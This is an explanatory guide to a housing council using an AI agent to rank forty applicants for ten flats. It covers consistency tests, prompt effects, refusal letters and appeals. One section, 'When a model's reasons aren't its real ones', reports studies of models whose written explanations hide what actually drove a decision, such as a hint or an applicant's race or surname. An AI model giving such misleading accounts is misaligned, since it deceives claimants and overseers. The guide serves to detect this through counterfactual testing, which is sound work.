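Five households form ten groups of three. In a group without a contradiction, exactly one household beats both of the others, so the last column counts these groups. The column adds up to eight, which leaves two circular triads. One is B, C and E, and the other is B, D and E. The largest possible number of circular triads among n households is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, so here it is five. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

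Whether these contradictions matter depends on how many flats there are. If there is one, household A gets it because it beat every other household. If there are two, households B and C are tied for the second with two wins each. The council could give it to B, which beat C directly, but household E could then object that the agent ranked E ahead of B. Both contradictions depend on the comparison between E and B, so an officer should review it.

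With five households, a coefficient of 0.6 is only weak evidence that the agent was following some kind of order. If the agent had tossed a coin for every comparison, each group of three households would have had a one-in-four chance of being circular, and the coefficient would have averaged 0.5. With forty households, coin tossing would give an average of only about 0.07, so a coefficient of 0.6 would be much stronger evidence.

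The coefficient measures contradictions within a single run. To compare two runs, Pokharel and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both runs rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the first run ranks five households A, B, C, D, E and the second ranks them A, C, B, D, E, the runs differ only on the order of B and C. They agree on the other nine pairs, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

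An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a program shuffled the households at the start of each run and answered every question from that order, its answers within a run would never contradict each other, but the next run would produce an unrelated list. A program that always gave the same contradictory answers would produce the same list every time.

Tau can also be high when the difference between two runs matters a great deal to someone. If two runs rank forty households identically except for swapping the tenth and eleventh, tau is 0.997, but a different family gets the last flat. The council should therefore also count how many households move across the cut-off. Neither measure detects a consistent bias. An agent that marked down every applicant with a foreign name by the same amount could score perfectly on both.

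### Homeless households and emergency patients

Pokharel and colleagues applied both measures to real records. They had three small models rank people seeking homeless services in St. Louis, based on answers to the questionnaires the city's services use to set priorities. The models also ranked 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Each run used about 40% of the possible pairs, because comparing every pair would have taken too long. The table leaves out a fourth group, 325 single adults.

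| People ranked | Measure | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | Consistency within a run | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 561 young people | Tau between runs | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 698 families | Consistency within a run | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 698 families | Tau between runs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 500 emergency patients | Consistency within a run | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
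| 500 emergency patients | Tau between runs | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least within a run. Pokharel and colleagues describe Qwen as reliably the most stable between runs, but it led substantially only when ranking the families. For the emergency patients, it led DeepSeek by less than 0.001, which is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

Among the families, about 5% of groups of three were circular with Qwen and about 3% with Llama. A tau of 0.88 means two runs put about 6% of pairs in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement comes from each run sampling different pairs, so the models may be more stable than they appear. The researchers recommend collecting more comparisons when the coefficient is high but tau is low. More comparisons won't remove the contradictions if the coefficient is low.

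A council can estimate the coefficient from a random sample of households, because the share of circular groups in the sample is, on average, the same as in the full list. Thirty households need 435 comparisons, which is a small job for a language model. The council should vary which household comes first in each pair, since the order can affect the answer.

An earlier study of the same St. Louis records, *Street-Level AI* (2025), found much less agreement between runs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B and an older DeepSeek model twice on each group. The correlations between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 0 again means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation for Llama on the families was only 0.13, while the later study got a tau of 0.88 with the same model and families.

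The two studies used different prompts. The earlier one asked which household should get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term programme. The later one asked which household was more vulnerable, defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years, and requested a short justification. The new prompt may explain much of the improvement, but nobody has tested the changes separately. That possibility is a good reason to repeat every test after changing the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

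A stable ranking can still follow the wrong rule. In the 2025 study, the models' rankings had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between about −0.20 and 0.22. Among single adults, a household that received intensive housing help had a 69% chance of having a higher official score than one that didn't, and about a 62% chance of being ranked higher by Llama. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models' rankings separated the two groups much better than chance. The official scores are themselves flawed, with evidence of racial bias, so a ranking that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong. But a council that tells its agent to follow a scoring rule can check directly whether it does.

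Pokharel and colleagues also looked at which answers predicted a household's rank. The most influential answers changed from one run to the next, and several were blanks. A housing council should test whether leaving one question blank changes an application's rank, because a family may skip a question about drug use or abuse for many reasons.

### How the set-up changes the answer

Adding one sentence can change an allocation, and its effect may depend on whether the model can see its previous answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would favour each of two patients. In the closest cases, treatment had an 85% chance of working for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, with the same benefit if it worked. The researchers instructed the models to focus on clinical considerations. They then added a social detail, such as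 that Person B was a primary caregiver, and asked again. They asked every model the second question in the same conversation in some runs and in a new one in others.

The effect of the new detail differed significantly between the two set-ups in 16 of 32 comparisons. Chance alone would have produced one or two. In 11 of the 16, the model moved further towards Person B when it could see its earlier answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually did the opposite. Being a caregiver or a parent, or having a lower income, tended to help Person B, while sex made no meaningful difference. The shifts were larger when the patients' medical prospects were closer.

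Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model asked the same question twice may infer that a sentence added the second time is supposed to matter. Their control sentences, such as a statement that there was no new clinical information, had no significant effect. Caring for a relative might be a good criterion for allocating housing, but it would be a problem if an agent counted it for families who sent the information later and not for those who included it in the original form. The council can avoid one source of this difference by giving the agent the complete file in a new conversation each time.

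The question a model is asked may also determine which standard of fairness it applies. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing a treasure. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning the researchers analysed often checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total, or whether another pirate had something better. They mostly considered their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap. Models also tended to be stricter than people. People said yes to 73% of the questions about whether a share was acceptable, and GPT-5.6 Terra said yes to 30%.

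Han and colleagues studied how models judge their own share, so the results may not apply to a model dividing things among others. The strictest standard, envy-freeness, would also be useless for the flats. It requires that nobody would rather have what somebody else received, and all thirty refused households would rather have a flat.

These studies cover the following models.

| Study | Models tested on allocation or fairness |
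|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; DeepSeek V3 and R1; Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-OSS-120B; Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite; Gemma 4 31B; DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash; Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Pokharel and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3 8B; DeepSeek-R1 (8B version); Qwen 2.5 7B |
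| Pokharel and colleagues, 2025 (rankings) | Llama 3 8B; DeepSeek 7B |
| Gibson and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini; DeepSeek V4 Flash; Kimi K2.5 |
| Han and colleagues (main experiments) | GPT-5.6 Terra; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; DeepSeek R1 and 70B; Phi-4 14B; Gemma 3 27B |

Developers have since released newer models, which may not behave like their predecessors. Llama 3.3 favoured lighter drinkers in one study, and most models refused to penalise drinkers in another, so even a single model's results may not hold for a slightly different question. A council needs to test the exact model, instructions and application form it plans to use, and test again when the supplier updates any of them.

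### When the council gives no rule

A model that receives no rule for weighing two considerations will still weigh them somehow. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emergency triage, where a model can err by missing an emergency or by sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing an emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send any patient with more than a one-in-six chance of needing emergency care. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that threshold rises to one in two.

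Yamin and colleagues asked models for each patient's probability of needing emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. From the two answers they worked out how each model weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals when given no instructions on how to do so. The weights varied widely between models, and also within the same model depending on how much reasoning it did. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and found it was good at telling which patients were at greater risk. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals.

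Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the requested direction but not as far as the instructions implied, and some smaller models barely moved without extended reasoning. But a council that states its priorities can at least measure how closely the agent follows them.

If the council hasn't said how to rank claimants, the agent should ask. In its October 2026 announcement "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and expects capable models to use judgement where instructions run out. In its constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should act, Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Neither principle settles whether damp should outrank two years of waiting. Good judgement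 here means recognising that the choice belongs to the council, even though the agent could easily produce a ranking without asking.

The question should be specific enough for the council to answer. Suppose nine households would get a flat under every criterion the council is considering. The agent can recommend them and explain that the last flat goes to the mother, the couple or the family of five, depending on which criterion the council puts first. It should say plainly that this is a disagreement about values, which more information about the three families may not settle. An officer needs to be responsible for answering by a fixed date, because the flat stands empty while the council deliberates.

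The agent can also offer a lottery, which the council might choose if it has tried and failed to agree on a principle. But the agent shouldn't hold one on its own initiative, because choosing at random can impose a value judgement just as ranking can. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, most models would have drawn lots where two-thirds of people wanted to choose a patient. The council should add its decision to its published rules before the agent finalises the list, so that it applies to all forty households, not only the three that prompted the question.

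## Hearing claimants and telling them why they lost

Once a council has chosen its rules and tested its agent, it can ask the forty households what the application form left out before finalizing the list. Afterwards, it has to tell thirty of them why they didn't get a flat. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that job seekers preferred hiring systems that explained their decisions, but this doesn't establish what a good explanation contains or whether it makes losing any easier to accept.

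### When being heard helps and when it backfires

People can value being heard even when it comes too late to change anything. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students gave their views before the target was set, some afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

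This is the best-known evidence that people value having a voice apart from its influence on the result. It isn't conclusive. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought their words might still affect it, so the students may have valued a small hope of influence rather than the hearing itself.

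Hildreth and colleagues studied a contest with a fixed number of prizes, which is closer to the case of the flats than most research on voice is. They asked 129 students to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then had four minutes to explain in writing why their ideas were better than other people's. The rest heard that the researchers normally asked for this explanation but would skip it this time, and they wrote about their home towns instead.

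Students who made their case were more confident of winning, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. As a group they had little reason to be, since half of them would lose however well they argued. They also rated the procedure as fairer, by 6.88 to 6.48 on an eight-point scale, but their greater confidence didn't explain this. A second experiment with 355 people found much the same. Feeling valued seemed to explain the effect on fairness ratings, but only when the comparison was with people who knew they had missed out on a hearing. An office that announces a hearing and then cancels it may therefore do more harm than one that never mentions it.

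The households could react the same way. If the council invites all forty to make their case, each may become more hopeful, even though there are still only ten flats. In the second experiment, Hildreth and colleagues also asked people to rate the experience once they knew the result. Winners rated it 0.66 points higher than losers, and people who had made their case rated it about 0.3 points higher than those who hadn't. The researchers found no sign that raised hopes made losing worse, but the prize was only a chance of a $50 gift certificate.

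The students also didn't know that the researchers had picked the winners at random and that their explanations therefore had no effect. People react differently when they can see that someone has ignored them. In the game that Corgnet and Hernán González (2014) describe in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, one player chose among several options and could first ask the other which they preferred. Players who asked did better if they followed the answer. If they ignored it, they provoked negative emotions and received less money from the other player. Even so, most players who asked were reluctant to change their minds.

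A housing office can't avoid this problem by doing what every household asks, because all forty want one of the ten flats. It can only show them that it considered what they said. This is easier if it asks a narrow question such as "What did the form leave out?", because households can answer with facts that the agent can add to the file. If it asks "Why should you get a flat?", they will make arguments, and most will lose. The council should ask the question before the list is final and tell households that only ten can succeed. It should later publish how many statements changed a household's place on the list, because applicants would be right to stop writing them if none did in round after round.

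### An AI interviewer and other people's stories

AI makes it easy to listen to everyone at length. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people accept a decision they dislike. Its 181 participants in the United States voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers then told everyone that each vote had gone against them.

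About half the participants had earlier spent around 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. After voting, about half of all participants saw a display of interviewees as small figures, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear these people describe their experiences in their own voices. The study randomly assigned participants to get the interview, the display, both or neither.

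| Outcome | Effect of the display | Effect of the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No significant effect |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 (p = 0.06) | No significant effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (p = 0.06) | 0.51 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.71 would put the average person who saw the display above about 76% of those who didn't. The display raised perceived legitimacy, while the interview made people feel heard but didn't increase their trust in the result. The effect on willingness to comply, the measure closest to acceptance, was about half as large as the effect on trust and much less certain.

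These figures for the display apply to people who hadn't had an interview. Among those who had, the display's effect on trust was only 0.18, which is 0.53 lower. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted more negatively when the vote went against them. The contest with the cardboard boxes supports this explanation, since making a case there raised people's hopes. One interviewed participant said in a follow-up conversation that when a vote went their way, "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it failed.

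Other participants wanted to know who had voted which way, how the researchers had built the AI, and why a proposal had failed, even if the explanation was only a sentence or two. One objected that being told the majority had decided is "not a reason", because it doesn't indicate whether the policy is good for business.

The study also shows that real testimony can make people trust a result it did nothing to produce. The recordings in the display were genuine, but the researchers had decided in advance that everyone would lose, and chose which profiles to show so that average support matched the invented result. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but one of them came to trust the display after hearing their own recording in it.

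All of this concerned policy votes, in which nobody lost a home to the person whose story they heard. A similar display for the flats would have the refused mother listen to the family that moved in, and reveal that family's private life to people who may resent them. The method fits the council's earlier vote on the criteria much better. Residents who wanted people in damp homes to come first could volunteer to explain why, and a household that lost under that rule could hear from them without learning anything about the other applicants.

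### Reasons about the case

Other residents' stories may explain why the council has a rule, but a refused household also wants to know how the rule applied to it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested refusal letters on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three people an authority had turned down: a refugee who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who applied for a master's in psychology.

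The letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, the shortest gave only the refusal. Another added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". A third described the general rule, which was to consider how many places the chosen centres had so that children could attend close to home. The last two added details about the child. One explained that she was refused because the centres her mother had chosen were full. The other gave a counterfactual, a statement of what would have led to a different result, which was that her mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

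Half the participants read letters signed by an official, and the other half read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. They rated fairness from 1 to 7.

| Reason in the letter | Gain when an official decided | Gain when the decision was automated | Remaining advantage of the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | More than 0.47 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 | More than 0.47 |
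| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | More than 0.47 |
| General rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| General rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Individual reasons improved ratings of both officials' and automated decisions, but they helped automated ones more, so the gap mostly closed. The remaining gap was statistically significant for the daycare place but not for the refugee or the student. The estimates imply that people rated an automated decision with an individual reason about 0.6 points fairer than an official's decision with no reason.

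This helps explain why, in the experiment by Esch, Werner and colleagues, describing an AI system in general terms did nothing for people who had lost. Telling a household how the system works is apparently much less useful than telling it what happened in its own case. But the participants in Germany were judging letters to imaginary strangers, and Henning and Langenbach measured fairness rather than acceptance. If acceptance rose by about 40% of the gain in fairness, as in the Swedish experiments, giving an individual cause would raise acceptance by roughly half a point. Even the empty reference to regulations raised the ratings, so a higher rating doesn't prove that a letter has told anyone anything useful.

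Giving the cause and giving the counterfactual worked about equally well overall. But people rated the cause as fairer for the daycare place, perhaps because the counterfactual sounded like a criticism of the mother. She had asked for somewhere within walking distance, and the letter implied that she should have been less fussy. A housing letter could easily make the same mistake, and no council should write "You would have received a flat if your daughter had been ill," even if it is accurate.

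Even the more successful letter did not explain why the children who filled the centres had priority, which a losing claimant would want to know. When there isn't enough for everyone, a claimant is nearly always refused partly because someone else had a stronger claim.

### Explaining a division or letting people change it

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, let people see what everyone else had wanted and received. They put 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each person spread points across a set of snacks and drinks to show how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm then divided the items among the group. Participants could keep what they received.

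The researchers asked people about fairness three times. The first time, people knew only who had received what. The second time, they had also read how the algorithm worked and seen a table of everyone's points and items. The third time, they had been able to try out other divisions on the screen, discuss them and change the result as a group. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, combine the separate figures that Lee and colleagues give for people who started out satisfied and those who started out dissatisfied.

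| Stage | Fairness of own share | Fairness of the group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After trying changes and discussing them | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation made little difference on average because it reassured some people and upset others. One woman who had received more than her partner wondered whether he had let her have the items because she was a woman. The table showed her that he had only wanted particular things. But others had been content until they saw that someone else had received items worth far more to them. Several learned that the algorithm followed an idea of fairness they didn't share.

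Letting people change the division had a much larger effect, even though only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed it. Many participants tried to find a better division and concluded there wasn't one. Others said the discussion helped because they learned why someone wanted an item, such as for a flight. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also had no comparison group that answered the questions three times without the other steps. People may also find it easier to be generous with crisps than with homes.

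The council can't let the forty households rearrange the list, since the thirty losers could outvote the ten winners, but it could give applicants a web page where they allocate ten flats among forty fictional families. Adding a family to the list would mean removing another. Someone who spends ten minutes on it may still dislike the council's allocation rule, but will have seen that every alternative leaves thirty families without a flat. The page should also let people change the rule, or they would learn only that the council had no choice.

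Lee and colleagues also found two side effects that matter for letters containing scores. Some participants felt unable to complain once a number on the screen showed they had done well. One woman hadn't received what she wanted, but found this hard to explain because everyone could see she had got her second choice. Others stopped blaming the algorithm and blamed whoever had entered the points. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." A family that receives a precise score may likewise assume there is nothing to argue about, or that it should have filled in the form better. The letter should therefore make clear that the score depends on a rule people can challenge.

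### What a refusal letter should contain

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Henning and Langenbach point out that the Act doesn't settle what form the explanation should take. A statement of reasons for an allocation should cover at least five things.

| What to include | What it allows a refused household to do |
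|---|---|
| The rule, and who approved it | Object to the right people if it thinks the rule is unfair |
| The facts the council used, including any the household added | Spot a mistake, and see whether anyone considered its statement |
| What separated it from the last successful household | Judge whether it came close, and which facts would have mattered |
| Any part that chance played | Avoid looking for a fault in its application when it only lost a draw |
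| How to object, and by when | Act while someone can still change the result |

The letter should also explain what the AI agent did and what a person did.

Suppose the council has voted for a points system. A household gets 20 points if its home is making someone ill, five for each bedroom it lacks, and one for every two months on the list. It draws lots among households within two points of the tenth-highest score. The mother with one dry but cramped room has 17 points, 12 for two years of waiting and five for her daughter's missing bedroom. The couple whose son has asthma have 24, which gets them the last flat. This is a bad letter to the mother:

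> Dear Applicant, Thank you for sharing your story with us. We were moved to read how hard you work to give your daughter a good life in such a small space, and we gave your application our full attention. Demand was exceptionally high. After a holistic assessment by our advanced AI system, we offered the last flat to a couple whose son has twice been in hospital with asthma. We are sure you will understand how difficult this decision was. We wish you and your daughter every success in finding a home.

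It is a kind letter, and an unhurried reader might even prefer it. But the mother can't tell from it whether the council recorded her two years of waiting, how close she came or what she could do next. It also gives away another child's medical history. Anyone who sees the couple move in will know whose son the council meant. A better letter would be plainer:

> Dear Ms Reed, We are sorry that we can't offer you a flat this time. Forty households qualified for ten flats. The city council voted for the rules on 3 March. A household gets 20 points if its home is making someone ill, 5 for each bedroom it lacks, and 1 for every two months on the list. You have 17 points: 12 for your two years on the list, and 5 because your daughter has no bedroom. You also told us that she has nowhere to do her homework, but the rules give no extra points for this. An AI system took these facts from your application,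 and a housing officer checked them. The lowest-scoring household that received a flat had 24 points. Nobody else was within two points of that score, so we did not draw lots. Please tell us by 14 May if we have made a mistake or missed something, such as damp or an illness that your home makes worse. You can also tell us if you think the rules are unfair. The enclosed page explains how to do this and where to get free advice.

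The mother may be no happier with this letter, but she now knows that a missing fact about her daughter's health could change the result, and that it would take another 14 months to gain seven more points just by waiting. The council shouldn't promise her a flat in 14 months, because the lowest successful score will probably be different by then. The sentence about homework also gives her something specific to dispute, since she can ask the council why its rules ignore homework.

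Giving only the lowest score protects the other families fairly well, because a total of 24 could mean either illness and eight months of waiting or three missing bedrooms and 18 months. But a neighbour who knew that the couple had scored 24 and had waited eight months could work out that the other 20 points came from illness, since a family of three is unlikely to lack four bedrooms. The letter therefore shouldn't identify which household had the lowest score or which flat it received. If the council offered only one flat in a round, even the score could reveal too much, and a range might be better.

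A refused household may reasonably want more than this, because it can't check from a total whether the couple's son was really ill. Lee and colleagues could show participants each other's preferences because few people mind others knowing which snacks they like. Medical records are private, so the council needs an auditor who can look at the winners' files on the losers' behalf.

### When a model's reasons aren't its real ones

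Ms Reed's letter is reliable because a simple formula produced the result. The AI agent only extracted the facts, so anyone can add up the points and get 17. Many councils will be tempted to let a language model weigh the applications as a whole and then explain its ranking, but the facts it mentions may not be the ones that affected its choice. Lee and colleagues doubted that their findings would apply to neural networks because nobody can lay out such a system's steps in a table.

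A false reason is riskier than an ordinary mistake because it can look sensible. Suppose the model ranks Ms Reed lower because of her surname, but writes that it did so because her home is dry. Her home is dry, and that would be a good reason to put her behind a family with damp walls. Neither she nor an officer who compared the letter with her file would find anything wrong with it.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job applications that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race or gender. When the instructions included realistic context, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning didn't mention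 race or gender as a factor.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may be more or less open, and exam questions differ from housing applications. But the result shows that an explanation can omit a decisive influence even when the model writes it before answering, and a refusal letter is normally written after the decision.

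The same thing could happen in an allocation. In the 2026 experiment by Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, details such as being a caregiver shifted the models' answers despite instructions to focus on clinical considerations. A letter that followed the instructions and listed only clinical facts would have been incomplete, and the losing patient could not have known that.

To tell whether the model's explanation is honest, the council needs evidence from the model's decisions. Asking the model isn't enough, because its answer, like the explanation, may have little to do with how it made the choice.

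### Changing the fact and running the case again

If the agent explains that Ms Reed lost because her home is dry, then she should do better when the home is damp. The council can test this directly:

1. Run the original application several times to find out how often she gets a flat.
2. Change the fact that the letter cites, leave everything else alone and run it again the same number of times.
3. Restore that fact, change something that shouldn't matter, such as her surname, and repeat.

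Each run should use the same 39 other households and a new conversation, so the agent can't see its earlier ranking or letter and try to be consistent with it. The table shows two possible sets of results from 20 runs of each version.

| Ms Reed's application | She gets a flat: stated reason holds up | She gets a flat: stated reason is false |
|---|---|---|
| As she wrote it | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
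| The home is damp and is making her daughter ill | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Only her surname is different | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In the middle column, the letter cites a fact that affects the result, and there is no sign that her surname does. In the last column, the letter is misleading, and the test has also uncovered discrimination. The council needs to make both kinds of change because an agent could respond correctly to damp and still take points off for a surname, in which case the cited reason would be true but incomplete.

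In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version of this method. They had a second language model alter facts in each question, measured how much each change affected the first model's answers, and compared the influential facts with those in its explanations. On questions about social situations, some explanations hid the influence of a person's identity. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

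A stated reason can be true even if changing the fact it cites leaves the result the same. A household in 38th place might rise to 15th when the council changes the test record to say the home is damp, and still miss out. Dampness clearly mattered, so the test should record the change in rank as well as whether the household gets a flat. A household could also have two problems that are each enough to rule it out, such as an income above the limit and no connection with the city. Changing either one alone would make no difference, so the council has to change both together and then separately.

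The altered application also has to make sense. If the tester writes that the home is damp but leaves in a surveyor's report describing it as dry, the agent may ignore the change because the file contradicts itself. If the tester adds a hospital visit to make the damp more convincing, any change in the decision may be due to the visit rather than the damp. Someone who knows housing cases should read the altered files before anyone relies on the results.

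Twenty runs will reveal a large effect, like the one in the last column, but not a small one. If a foreign surname reduces a household's chances from 10% to 5%, the council won't notice it in a single family's results, but it could detect this by changing the surnames in many applications and looking at all the results together. Testing three versions of each of the thirty refused applications, with twenty runs per version, would take 1,800 runs. A computer would finish them much faster than an officer could read the same files once.

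When a letter fails the test, the council should hold it back and keep testing changes to the facts until it finds what made the difference. It shouldn't ask the agent to write a more convincing letter. If the rules allow the deciding factor, such as the number of children, the letter can give it as the reason. If they don't, the refusal itself is in doubt, and an officer should decide the case again before Ms Reed hears anything.

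## Handling appeals and correcting mistakes

Suppose Ms Reed answers her refusal letter with a doctor's note. A faulty gas heater in her room has been making her daughter ill since January, but the application form asked only about damp. Under the council's rules, a home that makes someone ill is worth 20 points, so she should have had 37 points, not 17. The couple whose son has asthma got the last flat with 24 points. If the council had known about the heater, it would have given Ms Reed that flat and refused the couple.

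A tax office can refund someone it overcharged without charging the neighbours more. But the council has only ten flats, so each time it wrongly refuses one household, it houses another that its rules would have refused. The couple housed instead of Ms Reed told the truth, and their son still has asthma. An appeal can establish that Ms Reed is right, but the council then has to decide who loses out because of its mistake.

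### Three ways to put a mistake right

The council could reopen the list, hold back a flat until the appeals are over, or promise Ms Reed the first flat in the next round, which is six months away.

| Remedy | Ms Reed and her daughter | The couple and their son | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the list | Get the couple's flat now | Lose a flat they have already accepted | A family loses its home because of someone else's form |
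| Reserve one flat | Get the reserved flat in a few weeks | Never receive a firm offer | The flat stands empty during the appeals |
| Priority in the next round | Wait another six months | Keep the flat | One household in the next round misses out instead |

Reopening the list produces the result the rules required, and it does little harm if nobody has moved. But once the couple have given up their old flat, reopening the list could leave a sick child homeless. Reopening is easier to justify when the household that loses the flat caused the mistake, for instance by lying about its income.

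With a reserve, the council offers nine flats and tells the couple, in tenth place, that they will get the last one unless an appeal succeeds. If Ms Reed wins her appeal, the couple still lose the flat, but they haven't given up their old home. How many flats to hold back depends on how often appeals succeed. If each of the thirty refusals has a 5% chance of ending in a successful appeal, there will be 1.5 successful appeals on average. One reserved flat would be enough 55% of the time, two 81% of the time, and three 94%. But if the appeals take six weeks, three reserved flats will stand empty for that time while three families stay where they are. These percentages also assume that mistakes are independent. If the agent misreads "staying with my sister" in six applications, three reserved flats won't be enough.

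A promise of priority in the next round may help less than it seems to. With the heater on her file and six more months on the list, Ms Reed would have 40 points and would probably get a flat without the promise. But the mistake leaves her for those six months in a room that makes her daughter ill, so the council should replace the heater or pay for temporary housing. The promise matters more to a household whose corrected score is 25, just above the last successful score. In six months it would have 28 points, and the next round's lowest successful score might be 32.

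The most defensible approach is probably to hear appeals before anyone gets keys, keep one or two flats in reserve, and offer priority and temporary housing to households affected by mistakes found later. The council can still let some winners move in before the appeals are decided. If only two households have appealed by the deadline, they can displace at most the two lowest-ranked winners, so the other eight don't have to wait.

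A mistake in a lottery takes away a household's chance of a flat, rather than a flat itself. Suppose nine households drew lots for four flats, and the council later finds that it wrongly left out a tenth household, which should have had a 40% chance. The council can give that household a separate draw with a 40% chance of the next available flat, and the four winners can keep their homes.

### Wrong facts, a misapplied rule or an unjust rule

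Ms Reed complains that the council got a fact wrong. Other refused households may accept every fact on their file but object to how the agent applied the rule, or to the rule itself. Different people need to hear these complaints, because an officer who can correct a date has no authority to change the points system.

| Ground of appeal | Example | Who can hear it | What a successful appeal should change |
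|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The council recorded four months of waiting instead of two years | A housing officer who didn't handle the original application | That household's score |
| Misapplied rule | The agent counted a sister's living room as secure housing | A tribunal, ombudsman or other outside reviewer who can see everyone's files | Every file with the same mistake |
| Unjust rule | The points ignore children who have nowhere to do homework | The elected council, or a court if the rule may be unlawful | The rule, usually from the next round |

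If the agent misapplied a rule, correcting only the cases of people who appealed would be unfair. If it misread the living arrangements of six families and only one complained, the other five would have equally good cases. They may have stayed silent because they were busy, discouraged or unable to read the letter well. The reviewer should have the council correct the fault and run all forty applications again. This is another reason to finish appeals before handing over keys, since a fault affecting six families could change more than half the list.

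An officer who thinks the homework rule is unjust shouldn't quietly give Ms Reed extra points for it. Other children on the list may have nowhere to do homework either, and their parents may not have mentioned it because the rules gave no points for it. The council can vote to change the rule and apply the new version to everyone in the next round. If the rule broke the law, for example in how it penalised foreign nationals, a court may also have to decide what the council owes to households that have already lost.

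With an AI agent, the rule can change without anybody voting on it. A supplier's update may lead the agent to apply "secure housing" more strictly than before. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, including its versions and test results, and that the law specify when an update changes the rule enough to need a new public process. A housing council needs the same records for appeals. If it has deleted the version that refused Ms Reed, a reviewer cannot rerun her case under the same conditions.

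### Advice for next time and evidence about this time

Ms Reed could work out from her refusal letter how much longer she would have to wait to gain enough points. Such advice on how to succeed next time is called recourse. It is useful if the refusal was correct, but it doesn't help her find out whether it was. Contestability is a claimant's ability to challenge a decision with information that could get it reversed.

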